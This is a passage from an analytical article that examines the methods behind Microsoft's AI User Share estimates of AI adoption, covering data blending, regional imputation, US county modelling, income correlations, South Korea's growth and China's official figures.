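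For the same reason, AI User Share cannot support Microsoft's remarks about habitual use. In the May report, Microsoft wrote that demand in parts of Asia was helping adoption become "widespread, repeated use". It cited McKinsey research on companies in Southeast Asia and a Stanford report on attitudes to AI, but neither shows how often individuals return. Misra and colleagues similarly argued that DeepSeek was keeping its users engaged, since China's AI User Share stayed high after the chatbot's launch. But the share could also stay high if new users replaced those who stopped. To tell the difference, Microsoft would have to report how many of one month's users come back the next.

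### Half-years, quarters and rolling averages

Microsoft's January report labels its two sets of figures as the first and second halves of 2025. It also says South Korea rose from 25th to 18th place "in just three months", although it compares the half-year rankings. AP assigned the 16.3% to the three months to December and the 15.1% to the three months before that.

AP's period for the earlier figure, which would be July to September 2025, is almost certainly wrong. The January report's top 30 for the first half of 2025 matches the table in the technical paper, whose regional chart shows AI User Share "as of June 2025". AP's period for the later figure may well be right, since it agrees with Microsoft's Swiss press release, and the May report describes the rise from 16.3% to 17.8% as happening "during the quarter".

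Most of these descriptions would fit if each figure were an average of the last three months of its period. Microsoft plots Japan's AI User Share as a three-month average in the May report, and it treats its figures for the first half of 2025 as June 2025 levels when it calculates growth. But Misra and colleagues wrote that they pool data "going back to late 2024" unless they indicate otherwise, and they give no other period for their main country table.

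China's figures suggest that the table pools data from several months. The table gives China 15.4%, but a chart of three-month averages in the same paper shows its share rising from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek's launch in January 2025. A pooled figure would be below 20% because it includes the earlier months. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025, 16.3%, is also well below 20%. Either use in China fell, Microsoft changed one of its adjustments, or the half-year figure still includes older data.

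Microsoft applies its 90-minute filter by month and publishes three-month averages, so it probably averages monthly shares. If so, the figure gives less weight to people who use AI in some months but not others. For example, if 100 people each visited ChatGPT in only one month of a quarter, with a third of them visiting each month, all 100 would have used AI during the quarter, but the average would count only a third of them. The phrase "have used during the reported period" would then make the measure sound broader than it is.

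The choice of period changes how fast AI use appears to be growing. Measured between the midpoints of the periods, the world share rose at these rates:

| If the 2025 figures are | First to second half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | First to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over six months | 0.20 points a month | 0.33 points a month | 0.33 points a month |
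| Averages over the last three months of each half | 0.20 points a month | 0.50 points a month | 0.33 points a month |

If the published figures are six-month averages, growth sped up and then held steady. If they are three-month averages, growth sped up much more in early 2026 and then slowed by a third. If Microsoft averages all the data since late 2024 for each figure, the figures understate growth throughout, because such an average rises only half as fast as a steadily climbing share.

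## Countries where Microsoft has little data

Estimates for countries where many users refuse to send telemetry are blended with the global average, and estimates for countries with very little traffic use regional averages. Both methods prevent extreme results, but they also make countries look more alike than they probably are.

### Where most users refuse to share data

Two hypothetical rich countries illustrate the effect of blending. In both, everyone has a computer, and phones and computers generate equal amounts of web traffic. Among Windows users, 40% use AI in the first country and 15% in the second, compared with a global average of 20%.

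| Opt-in rate, relative to the world average | AI User Share, high-use country | AI User Share, low-use country |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the average | 64.0% | 27.8% |
| Half | 51.0% | 31.9% |
| A quarter | 43.8% | 34.0% |
| A tenth | 39.2% | 35.2% |

At an average opt-in rate, the estimates for the two countries are 36 points apart. At a tenth of that rate, they are 4 points apart, because both consist almost entirely of the global average. The high-use country's estimate falls by about 25 points, and the low-use country's rises by about 7.

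Blending also distorts changes over time. If a country's opt-in rate is a quarter of the average and AI use among its Windows users rises by 8 points, the blended share rises by only 2 points. If use there stays the same but the global average rises by 4 points, the blended share rises by 3 points. The estimate would also change if the opt-in rate changed, even if AI use did not.

Misra and colleagues apply blending to every country whose opt-in rate is even slightly below the average, which could be about half of all countries. Readers cannot tell which ones, because the technical paper mentions only "parts of Europe", and neither it nor the country tables in Microsoft's January and May reports give opt-in rates. Microsoft does not appear to have published them elsewhere. The closest it has come is a remark by Lavista Ferres in Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption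 across US* (2026) that many users in the United States do not opt out. The American estimate may therefore rest largely on American data, although Lavista Ferres gave no rate.

Denmark, Germany and Poland show a pattern that heavy blending could produce. Microsoft put their shares at 26.6%, 26.5% and 26.4% in the first half of 2025. All three then rose by 2.1 points in the second half and by 2.5 in the first quarter of 2026, so the gaps between them did not change. Taiwan and the United States started at almost the same level but gained 3.4 and 3.0 points in that quarter.

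Such uniform growth is surprising, since Denmark's economic output per person is three times Poland's. Blending may explain it, but the final estimates also depend on each country's devices and web traffic, and AI use may have grown at the same pace in all three countries. Blending has not made estimates uniform across Europe, since Norway, France and Spain were all above 44% by the first quarter of 2026.

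### Countries that share a regional average

To get an estimate of its own, a country needs at least 2 million people and enough monthly traffic, though Misra and colleagues do not say how much is enough. Where possible, they group countries that fall short with their neighbors, pool the data and calculate one AI share for the whole group. Of the 147 economies, 111 have their own estimates and 36 have region-imputed ones. The 36 fall into six groups:

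| Group | Countries | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | Benin, Burkina Faso, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mali, Mauritania, Niger, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Togo | 8.7% | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| East Africa | Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania, Uganda | 6.4% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Central Africa | Cameroon, Central African Republic, Chad, Congo, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 7.0% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
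| Southern Africa | Angola, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique | 8.9% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Northern South America | French Guiana, Guyana, Suriname, Venezuela | 8.3% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| Central Asia | Afghanistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan | 5.1% | 5.6% | 6.1% |

More than a billion people live in these countries. Only French Guiana, Guyana and Suriname have fewer than 2 million inhabitants, so the other 33 must have had too little traffic. This is odd for Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people but no estimate of its own, while Gambia, with fewer than 3 million, has one. The paper does not explain the difference. Russia, Iran and China also have their own estimates, although Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry from these countries is limited.

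Microsoft leaves some small countries out of the ranking, including Estonia, Iceland and Luxembourg. French Guiana, with about 300,000 people, is included only because Microsoft could group it with its neighbors.

A regional average can be far from a country's true figure. The paper's figures imply that about 69% of people in Ghana use the internet, compared with 18% in Burkina Faso. Both countries are assigned the regional average of 8.7%, which is probably too low for Ghana and too high for Burkina Faso. Turkmenistan and Afghanistan also share a figure, although Turkmenistan's economic output per person is about 20 times Afghanistan's and Misra and colleagues find that AI use closely follows income.

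The paper's appendix puts AI use among Uganda's connected population, the people who use the internet, at 66%, above Singapore's 61%. Uganda's figure is plainly wrong. Misra and colleagues calculated it by dividing the East African average for AI use, 6.4%, by the share of Ugandans who use the internet, about 10%. But that average also reflects countries such as Tanzania, where nearly three times as large a share of people are online. The paper leaves countries with regional averages out of its main analysis of connected populations but still prints their results in the appendix.

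Regional averages cause less error in totals than in estimates for individual countries. If the West African average is right, multiplying it by the group's working-age population gives the right number of users, even if adoption differs widely between Ghana and Burkina Faso.

### Effects on rankings and news stories

In the technical paper, Misra and colleagues mark all 36 countries with a dagger and the note "Region-imputed estimate due to insufficient telemetry coverage." The country tables in Microsoft's January and May reports have no such mark. The reports' world maps have a category for insufficient data, but the January table lists Nigeria at 9.3% without indicating that this is a figure for West Africa. Our World in Data warns that some countries have regional averages, and that many in sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values. Microsoft has probably kept the same groups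 since, as its September release still covered 147 economies, according to MediaPost.

All 36 countries are among the bottom 55 in the January table, so rankings near the top are unaffected. Lower in the table, the order can be meaningless. Benin and Togo have the same percentage, for example, but Benin ranks 97th and Togo 108th because Microsoft lists the West African countries alphabetically.

The groups can also change the ranks of countries that have their own estimates, such as Lesotho. Its share rose from 8.8% to 9.1% during 2025 and to 9.8% in early 2026, but its rank fell from 98th to 109th and then to 114th. The 12 West African countries overtook it together because they all have the same regional average, and the four in northern South America later did so for the same reason.

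News stories can present regional averages as measurements of individual countries. The South African site IT-Online referred to "the 147 economies measured", although Microsoft estimated only 111 individually. This does not cast doubt on South Africa's own rank of 46th, because every country with a regional average ranks far below it. But a story reporting that AI use in Nigeria had risen by 0.8 points in early 2026 would be wrong, because Microsoft calculated that increase for West Africa as a whole. The figures also cannot show whether Nigerians use AI more than Ghanaians do, or whether a government program in either country has worked.

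### How Microsoft estimated AI use in American counties

Microsoft handled small samples more carefully in its May 2026 study of the United States. Many of the country's 3,143 counties have few Windows users, and Microsoft assigns users to counties by their internet addresses, which can put people near a border in the wrong county. Tourists also add noise. Misra and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which combines a county's data with what would be expected from similar places, instead of giving every small county the same average.

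The first part of the model describes the expected rate of AI use in a county:

logit(μ) = national baseline + age and urban effects + state effect + neighbor effect + remaining variation

Here μ is the county's underlying rate of AI use, and logit(μ) is the natural logarithm of μ ÷ (1 − μ). The model adds up effects on the logit scale so that the resulting rate always stays between 0% and 100%. Suppose the baseline is 25%, which has a logit of −1.10. If a young population adds 0.5, the state adds 0.1 and high use in neighboring counties adds 0.2, the total is −0.30, which converts back to a rate of about 43%.

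The second part compares that rate with the share of AI users that Microsoft actually observed. The model treats the observed share as varying randomly around μ, with a typical deviation of:

√(μ × (1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

The precision, κ, is higher in counties with more users. If the underlying rate is 25%, the observed share typically deviates from it by 1.4 points when κ is 1,000 and by 9.4 points when κ is 20. An observed share of 35% would therefore be strong evidence of unusually high AI use when κ is 1,000, but could easily be due to chance when κ is 20. This is why the estimate for a county with little data stays closer to the value predicted from its neighbors, state and population.

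The estimate for Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, depends largely on the county's own data, while the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, is based almost entirely on neighboring counties, the ages of its residents and its rural location.

Misra and colleagues then replaced the results for 268 counties with simpler estimates based on age and state. They considered the model unreliable in these counties, for example because locating users by internet address had placed too many there. Finally, they adjusted every county's estimate for its computers, smartphones and internet access, and scaled the results to match the national AI User Share.

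### Differences within the United States

Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) put AI use at 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.7% in counties with smaller towns and 16.2% in rural ones. Maryland had the highest state rate at 36.3%, followed by Utah at 35.7% and Texas at 35.3%, according to Route Fifty. West Virginia, Maine, Montana, Mississippi and Vermont were among the lowest.

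Washington, D.C. had the highest adoption rate of the 35 largest metropolitan areas, at almost 40% (Axios, *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines*, 2026). A separate Axios story (2026) on Minnesota, which ranked 38th among the states, reported rates of 28.4% in metropolitan counties and 13.1% in rural ones. Minnesota's rural population therefore only partly explains its low rank, since its metropolitan counties are also below the national metropolitan average.

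College towns had some of the highest adoption rates. The highest for any county or equivalent area was 73.7%, in the city of Williamsburg, Virginia (Lichtenberg, 2026, *America's new AI map shows something surprising*), compared with 70.1% for the UAE in the same quarter. A high rate is plausible because Williamsburg is home to the College of William & Mary, but the exact percentage is doubtful. The city has only about 15,000 residents, so the sample is small, and laptops brought by its many tourists could affect the result.

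The method contributes to some of these patterns. A rural county with almost no data gets a low estimate because AI use is low in other rural counties, and a college town with little data gets a high one because it has many young adults. Adjusting for computers and internet access probably widens the urban-rural gap further. The gap is still likely real, because the model estimates the rural effect from counties that do have data. But the model could easily miss a small rural county where AI is unusually popular.

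Misra and colleagues knew of no independent county-level figures to check their estimates against. Instead, they removed one state at a time and predicted AI use in its counties from the relationships with age and urban location found in the other states. Across 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 regular users each, these predictions differed from the full model's estimates by an average of 2.0 points, with a correlation of 0.88.

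This is good evidence that the same relationships hold in different states, but weaker evidence that the percentages are right, because the predictions and the full estimates use the same kind of telemetry and the same later adjustments. The test also leaves out the counties with the fewest users, whose estimates depend most on the model.

In a separate test, adding data from neighboring counties reduced the prediction error by 10% to 18% in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, but made little difference or slightly increased it in Texas and New York. Misra and colleagues also point to surveys by Pew and Gallup that found more AI use among younger adults. These surveys support the general pattern, but not a figure as precise as Williamsburg's 73.7%.

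Microsoft could use a similar model for countries with little traffic. Ghana's estimate could then reflect its internet access and income, and would probably be higher than Burkina Faso's. The model would have less data to draw on, because only 111 countries have their own estimates, and those countries differ more than American counties do. It also would not account for people who opt out of sharing data, which Misra and colleagues list as a limitation of the county study too.

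### Missing margins of error

The technical paper and the January and May reports give no margins of error for the national estimates. The paper even gives regional averages to two decimal places, such as 5.15% for Turkmenistan.

Misra and colleagues did not publish their uncertainty ranges for the American counties, and their paper shows margins of error only for the relationship between AI use and local industries. An error in the national figure of 31.3% would affect every county's estimate. If the true national share were 25%, Microsoft's scaling would reduce Williamsburg's estimate from 73.7% to about 59%.

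The usual margin of error, which covers only random sampling error, would be of little use for large countries. It would be about 0.1 percentage points either way with a million Windows users, 30% of whom use AI, and about 1.3 points with 2,000 users, 10% of whom use AI. Low opt-in rates or estimating phone use could cause much larger errors.

A more useful range would show how much each estimate depends on Microsoft's assumptions. For the hypothetical high-use country with a quarter of the average opt-in rate, the estimate is 43.8% with blending and 64.0% without it. If Microsoft published each country's opt-in rate and its estimate without blending, readers could see where blending changes the estimate that much.

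## Growth, income and the gap between richer and poorer countries

In its January report, subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide", Microsoft wrote that adoption had grown "almost twice as fast" in the Global North as in the Global South. By May, it was writing "more than twice as fast". Both comparisons use percentage points. Adoption has grown at similar rates in the two groups relative to where each started.

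| Period | North | South | Gap (points) | Growth in the North | Growth in the South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | | |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.8 points (7.9%) | 1.0 point (7.6%) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 2.8 points (11.3%) | 1.3 points (9.2%) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.3 points (4.7%) | 0.8 points (5.2%) |

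The last row comes from RYT9's account of the September report. Rounding could explain the South's slightly higher relative growth in that row, as well as the North's slight lead in late 2025. The North clearly grew faster in relative terms only in the first quarter of 2026.

China explains that exception, because it has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people and its estimate barely moved that quarter, from 16.3% to 16.4%. Without China, the South's share would have risen from about 13.4% to 15.1%, a growth rate of roughly 12%, slightly more than the North's. But Microsoft has limited telemetry from China, so the flat estimate may be wrong.

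The gap in percentage points measures how much more common AI use is in the North, where 12.6 more people in every hundred used AI in the second quarter of 2026 than in the South. Relative growth measures how fast each group's number of users is increasing. The world averages imply that the South has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people, so it has more users despite its lower rate of use. At Microsoft's estimated rates, it had nearly 700 million users in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 300 million in the North, and it had gained about twice as many users as the North since the first half of 2025.

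If the Global South keeps gaining 0.8 percentage points a quarter, it will reach 22.9% adoption in about two years, roughly three years after the Global North did.

The gap in percentage points would probably widen at this stage even if the South were following the North's path with a delay. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few non-users remain. The gap grows while the leading group is in the fast phase and shrinks when the other group reaches it. Four observations over little more than a year are too few to tell a temporary gap from a lasting one.

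Microsoft has not measured growth consistently. In January, it ranked countries by percentage-point increase and observed that the top ten were all high-income economies. Ranked by relative growth, the top five would have included Thailand, Mongolia and Laos, along with South Korea and Japan. In May, Microsoft switched to relative growth to show a "growth wave" in Asia. That list included Laos, which had risen 31%, or 1.8 points, since the first half of 2025, but not Singapore, which had gained 4.8 points.

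### How the formula can widen the gap

Some of the widening may come from how Microsoft calculates AI User Share. This is an inference from the published formula, since Microsoft has not reported how much each part of it contributes to growth.

Suppose two countries differ only in their device factor, Microsoft's score for how common computers are. In both, the share of Windows users who use AI rises from 20% to 24%, phones and computers carry equal web traffic, and the data doesn't need blending with the global average.

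| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Device factor | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| AI User Share before | 36.0% | 11.6% |
| AI User Share after | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Increase in points | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Relative increase | 17% | 19% |

The gap between the countries widens by 4 points, although AI's popularity among computer owners grew equally in both. Relative growth is slightly higher in the poorer country because Microsoft subtracts less there for people who use AI on two devices. The North and South show much the same pattern, with a large difference in points and a small one in relative growth.

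The effect is at least partly real. People without a computer or phone cannot start using ChatGPT, so the same rise in interest produces fewer new users where devices are scarce. But because of this effect, a widening gap is not evidence that people in poorer countries who have devices are taking up AI more slowly.

Microsoft attributed the widening gap to poor access to electricity, the internet and digital skills in the South. These problems help explain why the South is behind, but access presumably did not get worse in early 2026, so they explain a growing gap only through the kind of multiplication shown above.

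Microsoft does not say in its reports whether it updates its device and mobile scaling factors between releases. If it keeps them fixed, the estimates miss growth from people buying their first computer. The estimates could even fall, because these new owners enter the telemetry and may use AI less than established owners. Fixed factors would understate growth most in countries where device ownership is rising fastest, many of which are probably in the Global South.

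### Income and AI use

Misra and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between AI User Share and economic output (GDP) per person. A Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Five countries from the paper's appendix show how it works, with rank 1 as the lowest:

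| Country | GDP per person | Rank | AI User Share | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $2,481 | 1 | 14.2% | 1 | 0 |
| Jordan | $4,456 | 2 | 25.4% | 4 | 4 |
| China | $12,614 | 3 | 15.4% | 2 | 1 |
| Japan | $33,767 | 4 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
| United States | $82,769 | 5 | 26.3% | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 120, or 0.7. The correlation for all countries is 0.83, so the full ranking follows income more closely than in this small example, but with many exceptions. The UAE, the United Kingdom and Finland all have a GDP per person of about $50,000, yet their AI User Shares in the first half of 2025 were 59%, 36% and 26%.

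Chance is very unlikely to have produced a correlation this strong across so many countries. The method could have produced part of it, however, because people in richer countries can afford more computers, and Microsoft multiplies by a factor for device access to calculate AI User Share. If exactly 20% of Windows users used AI in every country, and phones and computers carried equal traffic everywhere, AI User Share would still range from 4% in the country with the fewest devices to 36% in those with the most. Its correlation with income would then be exactly the correlation between computers and income. All but nine of the 147 published estimates for the first half of 2025 fall between 4% and 36%.

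Phones carry a larger share of web traffic in many poorer countries, so the mobile scaling factor raises those countries' estimates. This probably weakens the link between income and estimated adoption that is built into the method. Microsoft could measure how much of that link remains by comparing income with the share of Windows users who use AI, before any adjustment for devices. It has not published those shares.

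The link with income also appears in Anthropic's data, which suggests that it is not just a product of Microsoft's formula. Anthropic divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population and does not adjust for devices. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that use rises with income across countries and, less closely, across American states. Income explained less than half of the variation between states, but a state with 1% higher GDP per person had about 1.8% higher use on average.

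The comparison between states is useful because computers are common in all of them, so a shortage of devices is unlikely to explain much of the difference. However, the District of Columbia may exaggerate the result. It had 3.82 times as much Claude use as its working-age population would predict, and commuters from Maryland and Virginia inflate its output per resident. Anthropic also measures how much people use a single product rather than how many people use AI, so its figures support the general link with income but cannot confirm a correlation of 0.83 for the number of AI users.

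Misra and colleagues also noticed that AI use rises more slowly with income among rich countries, most of which had usage rates between 25% and 45%. They suggested that this might indicate "a potential ceiling to AI adoption given current conditions". Later estimates suggest that any ceiling is higher, since Ireland, France and Norway were all above 49% by the second quarter of 2026, according to RYT9.

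The levelling off may also partly result from Microsoft's method, because more computers no longer raise the estimate for countries at the top of its device scale. Misra and colleagues described the United States and Denmark as "underperforming" for their income. Blending may lower the estimates for some rich European countries, which could explain some of Denmark's shortfall.

Microsoft attributes the UAE's lead to early government action, beginning with the appointment of an AI minister in 2017. It also pointed to trust in AI, which was 67% in the UAE and 32% in the United States in the Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey. But according to Microsoft, trust in Western Europe averages the same as in the United States, and France and Ireland had much higher AI User Shares than the United States. Trust may help explain the UAE's position, but it does not explain the ranking as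 a whole.

### AI use among people who are online

Misra and colleagues argue that people in many poorer countries are eager to use AI but lack internet access. To show this, they estimate how common AI use is among each country's connected population:

C = A ÷ I

The share of internet users who use AI can be estimated by dividing a country's AI User Share by the share of its population that uses the internet. Zambia's AI User Share is 11.7% and about 34.4% of its people are online, so an estimated 34% of its internet users use AI. Pakistan's AI User Share is 10%, and the estimate for its internet users is 33%.

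The researchers compared the 15 countries with the lowest internet access with the other countries that have their own estimates. On average, 23% of people with internet access used AI in the first group and 20% in the second. The researchers concluded that the main barrier in the first group is internet access rather than lack of demand.

This result depends on how the countries are averaged. A simple average of the figures in the paper's appendix reverses it, giving about 21% for the 15 countries with the lowest access and 23% for the rest. The published 23% and 20% match averages weighted by working-age population, although Misra and colleagues do not mention weighting. Pakistan has about a third of the working-age people in the low-access group, while China and India together have about half of those in the other group. Without Pakistan, the low-access group's weighted average drops to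 about 18%, below the 20% for the other countries.

Figures for the whole North and South also contradict the idea that connected people in poorer countries use AI more. In May, Microsoft published the first four rows of this table, and dividing them gives the last two:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
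| Use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| AI users per 100 internet users | 30.5 | 23.4 |
| AI users per 100 people with digital skills | 39.2 | 32.0 |

Internet access is still a large barrier, but probably not the only one. If 90.1% of people in the South were online and 23.4% of them used AI, the South's AI User Share would be about 21%, which would close roughly half of the 12.1-point gap with the North.

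The adoption rate among connected people is also less reliable where internet access is low, because a small error in the share of people online changes the rate a lot. If 45% of Pakistanis were online instead of the 29% that the paper's figures imply, the rate would be 21% instead of 33%.

A difference in age ranges could also inflate the rates. AI User Share covers people aged 15 to 64, but some countries' internet figures may include children. For example, if 60% of a country's people are of working age, half of that group is online, and nobody else is, then 30% of the whole population is online. If 12% of working-age people use AI, the true rate among those online is 24%, but dividing 12% by 30% gives 40%. The error is largest in countries where many children are offline, and these countries are mostly poor.

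The minimum device factor of 0.1 may inflate AI User Share in countries with few computers, and dividing by a low rate of internet access also magnifies any such excess.

The least plausible rates, such as Uganda's 66%, come from dividing a regional average for AI use by a single country's internet access. Tanzania has the same regional average but 28% internet access, so its rate is 23%. If connected Ugandans used AI at Tanzania's rate, Uganda's AI User Share would be about 2%. The same method produces rates of 55% for Burundi, 51% for Chad and 48% for Burkina Faso, all higher than the rates for Norway and France.

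As further evidence of demand, Misra and colleagues cite Google searches for "ChatGPT", which were unusually common in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama. Pakistan fits their argument well, but Sri Lanka does not, because they estimate that only 12% of its connected people used AI, one of the lowest rates among the 15 countries. Searches are also weak evidence of use because people may search for a tool after reading about it.

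Even if the rates were accurate, they would describe only people who are online now. In a country where only a third of people use the internet, those people are probably richer, better educated and more urban than the rest of the population. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who come online later may have weaker digital skills and take up AI more slowly. If internet access in Zambia doubled and the newcomers used AI at half the current rate, AI User Share would rise from 11.7% to about 17.6%, compared with 23.5% if they used AI as much as people already online.

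### South Korea's rise

South Korea's AI User Share rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second half, then to 37.1% and 40.6% in the first two quarters of 2026. Over that time, the country climbed from 25th place to 12th, and its share grew by 57%, compared with 25% for the world.

Microsoft called the increase in late 2025 a "dramatic leap" and attributed it to government policy, better AI models for the Korean language, and a viral trend for AI-generated images.

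This account leaves out most of South Korea's increase, which came before July 2025. Microsoft also reported that the country's number of AI users had grown by 81% since October 2024, which implies that about 17% of working-age people used AI then. The share had risen by nearly 14 points by the end of 2025, and about 9 of those points came before July.

Government policy fits the timing worst. Microsoft listed decisions from July to November 2025, including a new national AI committee in September and plans for more science high schools specializing in AI. A committee formed in September probably did not lead many people to try a chatbot by December, and the planned schools had not yet opened. Microsoft also listed the AI Basic Act, but South Korea's parliament passed it in December 2024 and it took effect only in January 2026. Policy may matter more for later growth, for example if schools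 and public offices adopt AI tools.

Koreans used ChatGPT to turn photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, a viral trend that Microsoft dates to April 2025. The trend is a good candidate for explaining growth in the first half of the year. It could explain some of the rise from the first half to the second only if the first-half figure averages several months. For example, if 22% of people used AI from January to March and 28% from April onward, the average would be 25% for the first half and 28% for the second. The published figure would rise by 3 points even though use had not changed since April.

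The explanation that models got better at Korean has more support, but Microsoft gives the wrong release date for GPT-4o. It reported that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, scored 16 on a test based on South Korea's university entrance exam, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. It dated GPT-4o's general release to April 2025, but OpenAI launched the model in May 2024, and Microsoft's own May report includes a GPT-4o test result from August 2024. OpenAI added GPT-4o's image generator in the spring of 2025. The largest improvement in Korean, from 16 to 75, therefore came before the growth began. Of the two newer models, only GPT-5, released in August 2025, came out in the second half of that year.

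Japan's AI User Share grew by 14% in late 2025 and by another 18% in the first quarter of 2026. IT之家 reported that it rose from 22.5% to 24.7% in the second quarter, the largest relative increase of any economy. Models had improved in Japanese too, so the two countries' rapid growth supports the language explanation. But most of the improvement relative to English had happened by 2024. On one multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, and GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. On a harder test, the gap narrowed from 6 points for GPT-4o to 2 for GPT-5. If language was the main cause, users must have taken a year or more to respond to the larger, earlier improvement.

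Improvements in models' language skills also cannot account for all of the growth. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, AI User Share rose by 19% in the United States, where most people already had good models in their own language. It rose by 43% in South Korea over the same period, so models' better Korean is a better explanation for the difference between the two countries' growth than for South Korea's entire increase.

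None of the three causes explains why the largest gain, 6.4 points, came in the first quarter of 2026. By then GPT-5 was several months old and the viral images almost a year old. The effects could have arrived late, through word of mouth and gradual adoption at work. A change in Microsoft's adjustments could also have contributed, but it would have to be large to produce the whole gain. If 18% of working-age South Koreans used AI on a computer throughout, the ratio of mobile to desktop traffic would have to rise from about 0.86 to 1.29.

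Microsoft could test its explanations more directly with the telemetry it already has. If AI use rose suddenly in South Korea and Japan in the weeks after GPT-5's release, but not in English-speaking countries, that would be good evidence for the language explanation. In the May report, Microsoft plotted Japan's AI User Share against the dates of several OpenAI releases, but it used a three-month average, which blurs any sudden change.

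## China, Russia and the use of Chinese tools

Microsoft's estimate for China was 15.4% in the first half of 2025 and 16.3% in the second. Official Chinese figures for the share of the population using generative AI are much higher, at 36.5% in June and 42.8% in December, or about 2.4 and 2.6 times Microsoft's estimates. AIport compared the official June figure with Microsoft's second-half estimate, although they cover different periods.

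### The official Chinese figures

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that has reported on internet use since 1997, estimated that 602 million people used generative AI in December 2025, up from about 249 million a year earlier. Its 57th report, *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), defines a user as anyone who has used a generative AI product or service in the past six months.

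CNNIC surveys mainland Chinese residents aged six and over by telephone, calling randomly generated landline and mobile numbers in all 31 provinces and equivalent regions. It weights the results to match official population statistics. It puts the sampling error at no more than 0.64 percentage points for results such as the share of people online. That margin doesn't include errors that arise when people refuse to take part or misunderstand what counts as generative AI.

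The percentages are shares of the whole population, including children under six, whom CNNIC does not interview. TechNode (2025) wrongly described the 36.5% as a share of internet users. China had about 1.1 billion internet users, so the correct share would have been about 46%.

| Date | CNNIC, share of the whole population | Microsoft, share of people aged 15 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 17.7% | About 8% (three-month average before DeepSeek's launch) |
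| June 2025 | 36.5% | 15.4% (first half of 2025) |
| December 2025 | 42.8% | 16.3% (second half of 2025) |
| March 2026 | | 16.4% (first quarter of 2026) |
| June 2026 | Over 50% | |

The newest official figure comes from a separate CNNIC report on generative AI, released on September 29, 2026. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) puts the total at more than 700 million at the end of June. 王 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, describes it as an estimate but does not say whether it came from new telephone interviews. Both articles also report that 76% of users ask AI to answer questions, the same share as in CNNIC's December survey, so the new report may partly reuse older data. The figure of 602 million is therefore better documented.

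Different age ranges do not explain the gap with Microsoft. CNNIC publishes the ages of both internet users and AI users, which makes it possible to estimate how common AI use is in each group:

| Age | Internet users, December 2025 | Generative AI users | AI users as a share of internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 19 | 204 million | 159 million | 78% |
| 20 to 29 | 144 million | 128 million | 89% |
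| 30 to 39 | 208 million | 132 million | 64% |
| 40 to 49 | 181 million | 91 million | 50% |
| 50 to 59 | 214 million | 61 million | 28% |
| 60 and over | 173 million | 31 million | 18% |

About 412 million of the users were aged 20 to 59. Misra and colleagues equate 20% of China's working-age population with 195 million people, which implies a total of about 975 million. By CNNIC's count, then, at least 42% of working-age people used generative AI, even if nobody aged 15 to 19 or 60 to 64 did. If a third of the users under 20 were 15 or older, the share would be about 48%.

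The official figure may be too high. A rate of 89% among internet users in their twenties is surprising for a technology that fewer than a fifth of the population had used a year earlier. CNNIC's definition of generative AI covers content produced by "rules" as well as by models, so some people may have counted an older voice assistant. The Chinese government also has a national plan to spread AI through the economy, and high numbers would make the plan look successful.

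App data provide a check that does not rely on survey answers. QuestMobile, a Chinese company that tracks app use, counted 499 million monthly users of AI-native apps in May 2026 (TechNode, 2026). The count covers apps built around AI, such as chatbots, and excludes phone makers' assistants and AI features inside other apps. The average user opened these apps 92.7 times a month and spent 183 minutes in them. Such data may count some people with two phones twice, but Microsoft's 16.4% for early 2026 implies only about 160 million users. Even if CNNIC's total is somewhat too high, Microsoft's is much too low as an estimate of all generative AI use in China.

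### Why Microsoft's estimate is lower

Microsoft tracks DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen). It does not track ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao or Moonshot's Kimi. Doubao is the most popular assistant in China, with 382 million monthly users in May 2026 by QuestMobile's count, compared with 167 million for Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek. QuestMobile placed these three in its top tier, so Yuanbao and Kimi presumably had fewer users than DeepSeek.

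The three apps' user counts add up to 679 million, more than the 499 million users of all AI-native apps, so many people use more than one. Qwen and DeepSeek together had between 167 million users, if every DeepSeek user also used Qwen, and 297 million, if nobody used both.

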